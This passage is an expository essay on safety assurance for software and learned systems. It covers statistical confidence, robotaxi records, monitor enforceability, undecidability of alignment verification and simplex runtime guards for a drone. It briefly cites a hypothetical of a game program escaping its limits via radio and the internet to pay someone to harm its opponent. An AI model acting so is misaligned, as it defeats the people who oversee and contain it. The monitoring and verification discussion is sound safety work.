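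A system is fault-free only if all four claims in the assurance case are true, including the ones about the world. The 737 MAX therefore counts as faulty because its requirements were wrong, and aviation's good record with software that meets its specification supports only part of what c covers. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear accident as examples of how badly an assessment made before operation can go wrong. A team that claims a c of 0.9 is also claiming that its list of hazards is at least 90% likely to be complete, and the previous section showed how little direct evidence there is for such a claim.

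### Bootstrapping through early service

A modern airliner type may make between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights over its life, but flight tests before certification might provide only a thousand. Even with c at 0.9, the tests add almost nothing to a forecast that long. Rushby's solution is that regulators initially need only enough confidence for, say, the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet, and so on. This is called bootstrapping. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a new system will operate for 100,000 hours in its first year, and 10,000 hours of testing would be enough, given good prior confidence.

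Bishop and colleagues (2022) calculate how much future operation each step can cover. With c at 0.92, a record without failures supports 95% confidence that about five times as much future operation will also be free of failures. For a fleet of fixed size, two months of service would cover the next ten. But if a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so the fleet completes five times as much operation in much less than five times as long. One year of service then covers only about the next year and a half. In one of their examples, a manufacturer quadruples its production rate after five years, and the period covered drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes another three years to recover. A regulator could use such figures to decide how fast a fleet may grow.

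Provided c was right, the chance of a failure over the whole life of the fleet can never exceed 1−c, so even many steps at 95% do not together make a failure likely. Each successful step increases confidence that there is no fault to find.

Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping that rests only on tests and accumulating experience. Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it when it starts from justified prior confidence. They concede that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but reply that the risk is tolerable from the start and that experience then reduces the estimate further, in line with the British principle of keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable".

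This reply works if somebody has established that the initial risk is tolerable, which again requires a sound c. Without one, early deployment tests the system's safety on its users and, in the case of a car, on pedestrians who never agreed to take part.

A single relevant failure ends the argument, because a fault-free system cannot fail, so c drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage because it matches what people do when a supposedly faultless product fails, which is to withdraw it and then find and repair the fault. The repaired product then needs a new assessment. Aviation has a strong system for this: airlines report incidents promptly, investigators study them and regulators order corrections. Rushby cites a model by Peter Bishop in which such repairs substantially improve long-run safety, even if some are imperfect and the fleet keeps flying in the meantime.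 Bishop and colleagues warn that attempted repairs to machine learning systems might only make the failure rate fluctuate, with no lasting improvement.

### Opaque systems and changing conditions

When nobody can explain how a system reaches its outputs, there is little basis for c. Engineers cannot inspect a learned vision system for faults as they would a conventional program, and there is no long series of similar products known to be fault-free. Bishop and colleagues do not expect substantial confidence in fault-freeness for driverless cars sold to the public. They are more hopeful about a self-moving crane in a factory, where a simple safety monitor might be enough to prevent accidents and engineers could verify it thoroughly. (The next section but one deals with monitors.)

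For cars, Bishop and colleagues suggest starting from a weaker belief. Suppose simulations and track tests give 80% confidence that a car will have no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres. Over short distances, this is almost as good as 80% confidence that the car has no faults, because even at that accident rate, the chance of an accident in the first million kilometres is only 1%. A company that wanted 90% confidence of no accident could then drive three times the distance it had already driven. The approximation becomes less accurate as the distances grow, and the company would need new evidence, such as much larger simulations, to justify a lower limit on the accident rate.

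A change in the world causes a different problem, because past trials support a forecast only if future trials resemble them. A summer of safe driving does not show how a car will behave on ice. If the same situations occur in different proportions, q may change, but a fault-free system is still fault-free. If a new situation appears, c is in doubt too. At the level crossing described earlier, a sound design would remain sound if trains came more often, but not if a train came at twice the assumed speed.

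Engineers can still use some of the old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has finished its winter driving in a city and is about to start its summer there. In summer 9% of situations are adverse, compared with 14% in winter, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car will be at least as safe as before. The assessor also starts with 80% confidence that the car's failure probability is at most one in 10,000 situations in either season. Under these assumptions, 1,000 successful winter situations support a claimed summer failure probability of one in 1,000 about as well as 120 successful summer situations would.

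Winter driving counts for little as evidence about summer, even though the change of season probably makes driving easier and the car has already driven in this city. After a while, more winter driving stops helping, because it cannot remove the assessor's doubt about whether summer is really no worse. The assumption that the new conditions are no worse would not hold for a move to a harder environment.

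### As safe as a human driver

Self-driving cars might have an easier target than aircraft, because human drivers have so many accidents. Driving in America led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a self-driving car would have to travel without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. If its death rate were the same as theirs, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be (1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at 275 million miles. Strigini (2021) calculates that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

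Kalra and Paddock's 95% confidence means that a car worse than the average human driver would have had at most a 5% chance of such a good record. It is not a 95% probability that the car is safe enough. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated that probability with conservative Bayesian inference and found that the test distance needed depended heavily on what the assessor believed beforehand. An assessor with 90% prior confidence that the car was a hundred times safer than a human would need only 69 million miles, while one with 10% prior confidence would need 476 million.

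Those distances assume that nobody dies. Zhao and colleagues also considered a fleet that has 43 deaths while demonstrating that it is 20% safer than human drivers. It would have to drive about 5 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's method, and 79 billion by the conservative method with the same 90% prior confidence as before. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on machine-learning components, still treats mileage alone as an impractical way to demonstrate safety from rare catastrophic events.

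The public may not accept the human benchmark. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought even a tenfold improvement would be "nowhere near good enough". Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he said that 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. If driverless cars had to be a hundred times safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's distance would rise to 27.5 billion miles, making the target for cars nearly as hard as the one for aviation.

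### What a robotaxi record can establish

Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a human driver, produce the kind of record that Kalra and Paddock had in mind. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. The following table applies the 2013 human death rate to records of that length and longer. It gives the chance that a fleet would have no deaths, depending on how dangerous it really is:

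| Miles driven | Half as dangerous as human drivers | Equally dangerous | Twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 90% | 80% | 65% |
| 100 million | 58% | 34% | 11% |
| 275 million | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |

A record of no deaths over 20 million miles hardly distinguishes a safe fleet from a dangerous one. Over 275 million miles, it would be strong evidence that the fleet is not twice as dangerous as human drivers. But even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably have had at least one death by then, and after one death Kalra and Paddock's method would require about 435 million miles to support the same claim.

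Minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can collect useful statistics on them far sooner. If human drivers had a certain kind of crash once every million miles, three million miles without one would give the same 95% confidence. A good record on minor crashes is evidence that passengers and other road users are less likely to suffer them. Concluding that deaths will fall by the same proportion, however, requires assuming that minor and fatal crashes have similar causes in robotaxis and in human-driven cars. A robotaxi might avoid nearly all the small collisions that people cause through inattention and still fail badly in a rare road situation. Bishop and colleagues note that the link between early indicators of safety and actual accidents is still a major concern.

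An accident in San Francisco shows how a rare combination of events can matter. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the victim under a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged the victim for several yards. The accident would barely change an average crash rate, but the authorities withdrew Cruise's permission to operate in the city. Bloomfield and Rushby think Cruise's poor initial response probably contributed to that decision.

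The comparison group also matters. A national death rate covers good and bad drivers on every kind of road, while a robotaxi company chooses the cities where it operates. A fair comparison would use human drivers on the same streets in the same conditions, and it would require detailed records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides whether a car should intervene to avoid danger. Such software can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger, and a log that records only "failure" does not separate the two. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors using such coarse data could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they tried to be cautious.

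Software updates weaken the record further, because miles driven by last year's software are not trials of this year's. Suppose an old version has driven the 69 million miles without a death that Zhao and colleagues required. If the company is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, it can count all the old miles. If it is 99% sure, the new version must drive about 19 million miles without a death to support the same claim. At 80%, it must drive about 170 million. That is more than the old version needed, because the assessor had strong independent grounds for trusting the old version but trusts the new one only because it resembles the old.

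Beyond a certain point, driving the old version for longer starts to increase the distance required of the new version again, because the most pessimistic explanation of the old version's excellent record is that it was exceptionally safe and the new one is not. The company therefore needs good evidence about the update itself. This is hard to obtain for machine-learning software, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that using data from earlier versions is likely to be infeasible because engineers cannot explain how the learned models work.

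## How strong a property must be, and how weak it may be

The confidence c in these forecasts refers to a particular property. A company may have little reason to think that its car always drives well, but excellent reason to think that the car will never leave a walled test track. Weakening the claimed property can never lower c, because any run that violates the weaker property also violates the stronger one. A system with no fault relevant to the stronger claim therefore has none relevant to the weaker claim. But a claim can be too weak to keep anyone safe.

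### Three sets of runs

Consider a drone that inspects the panels of a solar farm. Its pilot is a neural network that learned from recorded flights, and nobody can explain why it chooses one route over another. Marked corridors run between the rows of panels, and a fence surrounds the farm. The owner might make any of these claims, each of which implies the one below it:

- The drone takes the best route, meaning the shortest one past every panel that keeps to the corridors.
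- The drone keeps to the corridors.
- The drone stays inside the fence.

A run is everything that happens during one flight, both to the drone and around it. Let B be the set of runs that could happen, as far as the engineers know. Let P be the set of runs that satisfy the claimed property, and S the set of safe runs, in which the drone hurts nobody. The claim guarantees safety if

B ⊆ P ⊆ S

where ⊆ means "lies entirely within". B ⊆ P means that the engineers can predict the property, because every run they cannot rule out satisfies it. P ⊆ S means that the property is enough for safety.

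Computer scientists have long used the left half of this condition. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a program as the set of its possible runs and a property as a set of runs. The program has the property if all its possible runs are in the property's set. B is usually larger than the program's set because it includes everything the engineers cannot rule out.

The whole condition puts into symbols Rushby's remark that a weaker property may be predictable when a strong one is not. Weakening P adds runs to it, which makes B ⊆ P easier to satisfy and P ⊆ S harder. Rushby mentions the drawback of a weaker property when he discusses monitors, where he expects stronger assurance the closer the monitored property is to the top claim.

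Uncertainty makes B larger, sometimes very quickly. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows to the size of the disks the ball bounces off. Nobody can then predict which disk the ball will hit next, but it is still easy to predict that it will stay on the table.

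If B contains any unsafe run, no choice of P helps, because every P that contains B also contains that run. If every run in B is safe, the engineers could in theory choose P = S. In practice nobody can list the runs in B or define S exactly, so they need a statement in between that they can compare with both.

### The drone and its fence

A drone that flies at 15 metres per second for twenty minutes can travel 18 kilometres. The engineers cannot explain the network, so they cannot rule out such a flight, and B includes runs in which the drone comes down on a motorway. The owner has to change the drone or the way she uses it, because rewording the claim will not help.

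She could tie the drone to a post with a 60-metre tether and keep the post at least 100 metres from the fence. The drone would then stay inside the fence whatever the network does, and the evidence for this would be about the tether and the post. She could also install a guard that takes over in time to stop the drone at the boundary, as the next section explains. Both changes shrink B. Using a drone too light to injure anyone it hits would instead enlarge S.

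Staying inside the fence is enough only if nobody else is inside. If a worker is cleaning panels, some runs that satisfy the claim are unsafe. The owner therefore needs to claim that the drone stays inside the fence and that everyone else stays outside it, which requires evidence about the gate and the workers as well. A stronger claim about the drone would restrict people less:

| Claim about the drone | What the engineers must understand | Where nobody may be during a flight |
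|---|---|---|
| Takes the best route | How the network chooses among routes | In the corridors |
| Keeps to the corridors | Whether the network can stray from a corridor | In the corridors |
| Stays inside the fence | The tether | Anywhere inside the fence |

The claim about the best route is the hardest to justify, but it protects no one that the claim about the corridors doesn't already protect. The owner cares about it only because she wants the inspection finished quickly.

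*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) describes a similar series of claims for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network with more than two million adjustable parameters uses camera images to estimate how far the nose wheel is from the runway centreline. The strongest claim is that the aircraft follows the centreline. A weaker one is that it stays within a set distance of the line, and a weaker one still is that it does not veer off the side of the runway. None of these claims covers running off the end, which the paper also lists as a hazard, so safety requires a separate claim about stopping.

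### When the claims are only probable

Engineers can rarely show that a property holds in every possible run. If they know probabilities, they can use this inequality instead:

chance of harm ≤ chance that a run violates P + chance that a run satisfies P but still causes harm

Weakening P lowers the chance that P fails but raises the chance that harm occurs while P holds. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tethered drone gets past the fence on one flight in a million, and that it stays inside but hits an intruder on five flights in a million. The chance of harm is then at most six in a million. Suppose also that the drone strays from its corridors on one flight in a thousand and hits someone in a corridor on one flight in a million. An argument based on the corridors can then show only that the chance of harm is at most 1,001 in a million. The actual risk is the same in both arguments,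 but the corridor argument gives a higher limit because it counts every departure from a corridor as if it hurt someone.

Sometimes nobody can shrink B in time. Rushby notes that when Air France flight 447 lost its airspeed data, no procedure could guarantee safe flight, because the margin between flying too slowly and too fast is small at that altitude. For such situations, he prefers an assurance case that accepts weaker evidence to one that stops trying to cover everything. A future autopilot could estimate airspeed from satellite navigation and recent readings. Its assurance case would still have to consider everything that could go wrong, but would provide less confidence that the estimates were good enough.

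### What a monitor can enforce

The tether works for any pilot, however badly trained. Similarly, software can enforce some kinds of properties, but not others, on an unknown program by watching it and stopping it before it violates them.

Alpern and Schneider distinguish safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property, such as "the drone stays inside the fence", rules out some bad event, and nothing that happens after that event can repair the run. A liveness property requires some good event to happen eventually, so a run that has not yet satisfied it still can. "The drone eventually photographs every panel" is a liveness property if we assume the battery never runs out. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the drone keeps to the corridors until it has photographed every panel, and it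 does eventually photograph them all" combines one of each.

A safety property in this technical sense may have nothing to do with harm. "The drone never turns left" is a safety property, but a run that satisfies it can still be outside S.

The word "eventually" also makes liveness properties awkward as requirements. *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2012) points out that it can be too weak, because the customer usually means "reasonably soon", and too strong, because the goal may become impossible. A photograph taken next year would satisfy the claim about the panels. If a crane permanently blocks one panel, even a perfect pilot would violate the claim.

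In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considers monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can use only what has already happened in the current run, and it must reject a bad run after a finite time. Schneider proves that these monitors can therefore enforce only safety properties. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file, and it needs no information about why the program does anything.

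Engineers who can only predict a program's behaviour may have to settle for a weak P, but a monitor can enforce a strong P by removing runs from B until the rest satisfy it. This can make the system less useful. Schneider observes that a monitor for a stronger rule also enforces every weaker rule that follows from it, but it may forbid harmless runs too, and in the extreme case it forbids everything. For example, a monitor that never let the drone take off would keep it inside the fence but make it useless.

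Halting a program does not stop the clock, so some safety properties are beyond these monitors. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), separate actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three units of time.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three units of time.

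A monitor can enforce the rule about logins by refusing them until enough time has passed. But if a request is still waiting when the deadline arrives, the monitor can detect the violation but not prevent it. Basin and colleagues show that if a rule can be written as a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states, a computer can determine whether the rule is enforceable and, if so, construct the monitor.

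A drone's momentum causes the same problem as the clock. A monitor can block a command to the motors, but if it waits until the drone reaches the fence at 15 metres per second, it can't stop the drone from crossing. It has to enforce a stronger rule that makes the drone brake earlier.

Monitors that can do more than halt a program can enforce more properties. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), study "edit automata", which can hold back a program's actions and insert others. Suppose the solar farm requires the drone's computer to file a flight log with every batch of photographs it uploads. An edit automaton can hold the photographs while the program behaves as if it had sent them, then release the whole batch when the log arrives. If the log never arrives, the photographs are never released. Until the log arrives, the program's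 own sequence of actions breaks the rule but could still be completed correctly, so the rule is not a safety property.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce every "renewal" property for which a computer can check partial runs, provided that doing nothing satisfies the property. A property is a renewal property if an endless run satisfies it exactly when the run keeps returning to points at which it would be acceptable to stop. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties. A rule that every resource a program opens must eventually be closed is not one when there are two or more resources, because a program could obey the rule yet always open another resource before closing the last open one, and so never reach an acceptable point to stop.

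Edit automata depend on being able to pretend that an action has happened. Ligatti and colleagues admit that this fails for an email whose reply the program needs, and for actions whose effects depend on when they occur. Flying is one such action. A monitor can hold back photographs for an hour, but it cannot undo a flight the drone has already made.

Some requirements are not properties of individual runs. Suppose the owner wants to prevent anyone who watches the drone from learning which panels she suspects of being faulty. Nobody can tell from a single flight whether she has succeeded, because that depends on whether the drone would have flown differently if she had suspected other panels. Schneider's main example of such a policy is the secrecy of information. A monitor that removes runs can even weaken secrecy. If the drone chooses its routes at random, they reveal nothing about her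 suspicions, but they may once a monitor blocks some of them. A maximum failure rate is not a property of one run either, so checking it requires the statistical methods of the previous section.

### Predicting the result without the moves

People can sometimes predict what an intelligent agent will achieve without knowing how it will act. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. To be confident of this, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city.

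*Vingean uncertainty* applies the idea to Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict all its moves, but they knew that it would choose ones likely to win. The article contrasts Deep Blue with an imaginary player, RandomBlue. In each position, an observer estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The observer therefore makes the same forecast of the next move for both players, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

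Winning at chess is a demanding result, but it is a weaker property than a complete list of moves that ends in checkmate, because the list implies a win and a win does not imply any particular list. Predicting a win without predicting the moves is therefore consistent with the idea that weaker properties are easier to predict. The prediction is unusual because it depends on knowing the player's goal and skill. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* compares Kasparov with a pinball machine. If you know the odds at every bounce, you can prove that the ball will reach the bottom, but knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to predict that he will win.

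For an assurance case, this kind of knowledge has two weaknesses. It gives only a probability, which depends on the opposition. Deep Blue won two games of its 1997 match against Kasparov, lost one and drew three. It also covers only what the system aims at, and Rushby observes that critical requirements seldom concern a system's purpose. He writes that people ask for a banking system that is secure, not a secure system that does some banking. If training has made the drone's network very good at inspecting panels quickly, the owner can expect quick inspections. She cannot conclude that the drone will stay inside the fence, and a more skilful pilot might be more likely to find a short cut across a neighbour's field. If training also penalised crossings, that would be some evidence, but nobody can examine the network and confirm that it learned to avoid crossing the fence in situations it didn't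 meet in training.

Predictions based on what a system can physically do avoid this problem. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) notes that a novice cannot foresee a chess program's moves but can predict that it will not upset the board, knowing only that it has no arm. He also warns that a perfect noughts-and-crosses player seems completely predictable unless it can use its own circuits as a radio transmitter, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. This is far-fetched for a noughts-and-crosses program, but engineers who rely on physical limits have to consider every way in which a system can affect the world. The tether limits where the drone can go, but a drone with a camera and a radio can still invade a neighbour's privacy or jam a signal from inside the fence.

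### Undecidability

A different objection comes from the theory of computation. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. For any program M, we can write a pilot that keeps the drone hovering while it runs M, then flies over the fence if M finishes. With an unlimited battery and memory, this pilot stays inside the fence exactly when M runs forever. A procedure that could judge every pilot could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing had already proved impossible.

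*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws a strong conclusion from this. It argues that no procedure can decide whether an AI system with fully general computing power is aligned, meaning that it behaves as people intend, when the range of situations is unlimited. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to everyday rules, such as a limit on the refunds that an AI agent may grant. For arbitrary programs, no analysis of behaviour can avoid all of these faults:

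- approving a program that breaks the rule
- rejecting a program that obeys it
- running forever without an answer

The usual reply is that engineers do not have to judge arbitrary programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program whose behavior is easy to predict because it just prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proves an undecidability result of its own but draws a similar lesson, that developers should build guarantees into a system from the start instead of trying to verify whatever system they have.

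A checker can always finish and never approve a bad program if it is allowed to reject some good ones. Developers then write their programs in a form that the checker accepts. Schneider describes one such method, proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a rule. The computer checks the proof before running the program, and this check is routine even when the proof was very hard to find.

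Engineers can even prove something about a program they do not understand, if they control what happens to its output. Suppose the drone's computer applies these rules to the network's requests:

- If the network requests an altitude above 50 metres, send 50 to the motor controller.
- If no request arrives within a tenth of a second, send the previous altitude again.
- Otherwise, send the requested altitude.

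If the starting value is at most 50, the controller never receives a value above 50, whichever network is on board. The proof takes a line or two and assumes nothing about the network. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the rules ensure that every combination of network and filter has this property. Monitoring has a similar advantage. Ligatti and colleagues report a proof by Hamlen, Schneider and Morrisett that monitors with access to a program's text can enforce strictly more properties than any analysis done before the program runs.

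Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to the drone's network. The network performs a fixed number of calculations for each image, and the battery lasts twenty minutes, so the number of possible runs of its software is finite. A computer could check them all in principle, but in practice there are far too many. The network that Asaadi and colleagues describe takes in images of 360 by 200 pixels with three colour values each. If each value has 256 levels, the number of possible images has more than 520,000 digits. Engineers would face this difficulty even without Rice's theorem, and they face it even when they need to verify only one particular network.

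*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* also argues from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a system might be safe without anyone being able to prove it. Under the theorem, any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. But the theorem does not show that the claims engineers care about are among those statements, and the claim about the altitude filter clearly is not.

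A more practical doubt is that proofs about software may establish too little about the physical world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects to proposals that would guarantee a failure rate of zero for complex AI systems in the physical world, and reports that nobody has produced such a guarantee for any engineered system. One of the advocates it criticises replied in the comments that they intend to design systems that people can verify. That addresses the problem of Rice's theorem but not the problem of the physical world. The altitude filter provably keeps any number above 50 from reaching the motor controller. A strong updraught could still carry the drone to 60 metres, so the claim about altitude also needs evidence about wind and motors.

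### Properties that nobody can define

In the drone example, S was the set of runs in which the drone hurts nobody. People usually expect more. Rushby lists "don't hurt me", "don't violate my privacy" and "don't lose my data" among the expectations that customers often leave unstated. If the owner claimed that the drone does no harm, she would have to decide whether harm includes frightening a horse, photographing a neighbour's garden or missing a damaged panel that starts a fire a month later. Counting the fire would also mean that a run could no longer end when the drone lands.

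Until she answers such questions, no one can prove the claim or build a monitor to check it. Bloomfield and Rushby note that designs that detect and correct errors also depend on well-defined requirements, because otherwise the system cannot detect that it has entered an erroneous state. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* cites earlier work on the "harming problem", the problem of computing whether an AI system would harm people. That work proved that no computer can do this for arbitrary systems, but the proof assumes that someone has already defined harm.

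Sometimes defining the property would require scientific knowledge that nobody has. Some advocates of formal verification would like a guarantee that a DNA synthesis machine will never produce a dangerous pathogen. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He says that biologists do not know what much of human genetic material does, and that a full analysis would require quantum chemistry. Better automated theorem proving would help engineers show that a machine follows a given rule, such as refusing to make any sequence on a list of known pathogens, but it would not help them work out which other sequences belong on the list.

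Engineers replace "does no harm" with properties they can check, such as a fence, a minimum distance from people or a list of forbidden sequences. They can sometimes prove B ⊆ P for such a property. S has no formal definition, so they cannot prove P ⊆ S and must support it with the kind of evidence used to support a list of hazards. Even a checkable property may not match its intended meaning. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the monitor detects every way of sending a message, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

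## Unpredictable systems: monitors and safe fallbacks

The owner of the solar farm cannot explain her drone's neural network. She can still let it fly if something simpler, which engineers do understand, takes over before the drone reaches the fence. The standard design for this is the simplex architecture. It has three parts:

- The main controller normally flies the drone. Nobody has assured it.
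- The fallback is a simpler controller that engineers have assured. It may be slow or clumsy, but it keeps the drone inside the fence.
- The monitor checks the drone's position and speed many times a second. It hands control to the fallback while the fallback can still stop the drone in time.

A monitor that can intervene like this is a guard.

### How simplex works

*Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented Simplex as a way to change a system's control software while the system is running. Engineers could try a new controller with an old, trusted one standing by.

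*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting task. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange a list's items but not add, delete or change any. A small verified program then checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand takes the place of the fast program.

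A drone cannot take back a movement the way a computer can discard a badly sorted list before anyone uses it. It may also be impossible to tell whether a single command to the motors is correct. Sha's guard instead checks whether the fallback could still keep the system under control after the command. If it could, the guard allows the command, and otherwise it rejects it.

Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. Boeing developed the normal controller specifically for the 777 and based the secondary one on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller performs better, but it should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary one can hold it stable.

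*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) defines the recoverable region as the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. This region is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has yet gone wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but which no controller can keep from crashing.

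### When the guard must take over

Suppose the drone is flying straight at the fence at 15 metres per second. It can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds. Stopping from this speed takes 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres, so the drone is in the recoverable region if it is at least that far from the fence.

A guard that waited until the gap was 22.5 metres would sometimes act too late. With 22.6 metres left, it would do nothing, and the network might accelerate the drone as hard as it could until the next check. The drone would then need 23.4 metres to stop but have only 21.1 metres left, so it would cross the fence at nearly 5 metres per second.

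The guard must therefore allow for the worst that the network could do before the next check:

- Distance covered in 0.1 seconds: 15 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 1.515 metres
- Speed after 0.1 seconds: 15 + 3 × 0.1 = 15.3 metres per second
- Distance needed to stop from that speed: 15.3² / (2 × 5) = 23.409 metres
- Total: about 24.9 metres

For any speed v, greatest acceleration a, braking rate b and checking interval t, the rule is to hand over if

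gap < vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b

It is easy to prove that this works. Suppose the drone is in the recoverable region at one check. If the gap is large enough to satisfy the rule, the drone will still be in the region at the next check, even if it accelerates at full power towards the fence. If the gap is too small, the fallback brakes immediately, and the drone stays in the region until it stops. A drone that starts in the region therefore never crosses the fence, and the proof does not depend on how the network chooses its commands.

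If the monitor checked only once a second, it would have to hand over at 48.9 metres, and the drone could inspect much less of the farm at full speed. A monitor that can read the network's next command can hand over later, at 24.0 metres if the command is only to hold speed.

A guard can also correct a command instead of replacing the controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that choose the safe command closest to the main controller's command. With 24.5 metres left, such a filter would leave the network in control but limit acceleration to about 1.6 m/s². This avoids abrupt braking but requires more computation.

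With a plain switch, engineers must also decide when to give control back to the network. If the network regains control as soon as the drone has slowed a little, the drone may speed up again and force another intervention, moving towards the fence in jerks. Some guards therefore keep control until a separate condition holds, for instance until a person has looked into the problem.

For more complicated machines, nobody can write the recoverable region as a short formula. Engineers can work out a region in advance, but to be sure it is safe they usually have to leave out many states from which the fallback would recover. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the current state at every check to test whether it reaches a safe state. These simulations become less reliable the further ahead they run. The method also requires a safe state for the fallback to reach. A drone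 can hover for a while and then land, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback might be to circle clear of obstacles.

An overcautious region makes the guard intervene unnecessarily. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the region grow during operation. When their guard overrules the main controller, a program tries to prove that the fallback could have handled the state the system was heading for. If the proof succeeds, the guard will allow that state next time. If it fails, the program searches for a short sequence of commands that would lead back to the known region, and adds it to the fallback. One of their test cases is a self-driving racing car.

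### What the guarantee assumes

The proof for the drone relies on the following assumptions:

- The drone is in the recoverable region when the network takes control.
- It can always brake at 5 m/s² and never accelerates faster than 3 m/s². If a tailwind cut its braking to 3 m/s², it would need 37.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. After a handover at 24.9 metres, it would cross the fence at almost 9 metres per second.
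- The monitor knows the drone's position and speed. If the position could be wrong by 3 metres, the guard must hand over 3 metres earlier.
- The monitor runs on time and the motors respond at once. A delay of half a second adds at least 7.5 metres.
- The network cannot interfere with the monitor, the switch or the fallback, for example by crashing a computer that they share.
- The monitor, the switch and the fallback have no relevant faults.

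None of these assumptions requires anyone to understand the network. The owner could replace it and keep the same proof, as long as the new network could not make the drone accelerate faster or interfere with the guard.

The assumption about braking is the hardest to protect. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that simplex copes with software failures but may not work after a physical failure, because the fallback's design assumes an undamaged machine. A drone with a broken propeller brakes differently, and the broken propeller might also be why the network is performing badly. Adaptive controllers have the same weakness, as the X-15 accident showed. A guard therefore protects well against a strange decision by the network, but much less well against damage that affects both the network and the fallback.

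People also disagree about how to assure the fallback. Maderbacher and colleagues complain that many papers on simplex assume a correct fallback, and they warn that without verification all the guarantees are lost. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* proposes checking the fallback during operation instead, which would allow even a neural network to serve as one. The two positions are compatible, because a guard can require a complete plan for reaching safety, check it, and keep the last plan that passed in reserve. Somebody must then verify the checker and the model of the machine that it uses, instead of the fallback.

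### How much a guard lowers the chance of failure

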